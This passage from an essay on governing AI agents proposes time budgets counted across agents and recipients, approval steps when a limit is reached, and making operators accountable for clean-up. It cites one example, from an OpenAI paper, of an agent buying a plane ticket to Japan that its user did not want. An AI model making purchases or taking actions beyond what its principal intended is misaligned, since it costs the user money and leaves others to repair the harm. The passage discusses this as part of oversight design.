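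The notice should leave out the reason for the change unless the principal has agreed to share it. Giving the reason can reveal private information, and nobody can undo that disclosure the way they could undo a calendar change.

### Budgets counted across many agents

A budget protects other people only if the operator counts the right total. Suppose a company allows each employee's agents to take up a combined 60 minutes of other people's time a week. If 95% of meeting moves are correct and each takes 10 minutes of the attendees' time, while each incorrect move takes 40, the average is 11.5 minutes. The budget then covers five moves a week, and an agent has to ask before making the sixth. If each agent had its own 60-minute budget instead, an employee could double the allowance by starting a second agent.

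Someone also needs to add up the time that agents take from each recipient. If 50 employees' agents each send the same supplier a question that takes two minutes to answer, the supplier loses 100 minutes while every agent stays far below its own limit. Within one company, shared software can track the total for each recipient and combine or delay questions.

This is harder between companies. Reid and colleagues describe many customers' agents independently reacting to the same small price cut and switching supplier at once. They suggest that the shared marketplace measure such switching, require a delay before transactions take effect, and pause activity when it becomes unstable. On the open internet, no organisation except perhaps the recipient can see the total, and the recipient would have to rely on its own caps or charges.

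Budgets can block useful work, particularly in an unusually busy week. They do less damage if an agent that reaches the limit can ask for approval instead of being refused. The operator can also exempt replies to people who wrote first, as AI Village does, and corrections that prevent a larger loss. Choosing who approves requests is harder, because a principal who wants the sixth move has every reason to approve it. A team might therefore have somebody else approve requests to go over the budget. Most weeks would not reach the limit, so that person should see few enough requests to read them properly.

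Another objection is that people impose the same costs on each other without any budget. That is true, and the five questions also apply to a person who moves a meeting. The practical reason to start with agents is that they make such actions much easier. An operator could base the first budget on what employees did before they had agents. If a typical employee moved three meetings a week by hand, a weekly limit of three would leave colleagues with about as much disruption as before. The operator could then raise the limit if the people affected agreed.

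### Who pays for the clean-up

When several parties could have prevented a loss, each can blame the others. An OpenAI paper illustrates this with an agent that bought an unwanted plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the operator could have required approval, the user could have declined to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have checked that a person wanted the ticket. The paper concludes that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

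For reversible actions, the operator is usually the best party to hold responsible first. It chose the permission, can change it for every user at once, and has the logs of what happened. It could recover some of the cost from a user who ignored a clear warning or from a supplier whose tool failed. An affected person could then go to one organisation without first working out whose mistake it was.

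How the operator pays depends on its relationship with the people affected. Within a company, the company can charge the team whose agent caused the disruption for other employees' time, so that the team's manager sees the total. Between companies that deal with each other regularly, a contract can set a fee for late cancellations or require the side whose agent made a mistake to fix it. A late cancellation fee also gives operators a reason to cancel early.

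Strangers are the hardest to compensate, because arranging to send a maintainer a few dollars for ten minutes' reading might take longer than the review did. The operator can do more for them by taking on work than by paying. Before the agent opens a pull request, a person on its side can test the change and explain why the project needs it. If they later withdraw it, they can give the reason in one sentence, answer any remaining questions and count the maintainer's time against the agent's budget, even though the project's code is unchanged.
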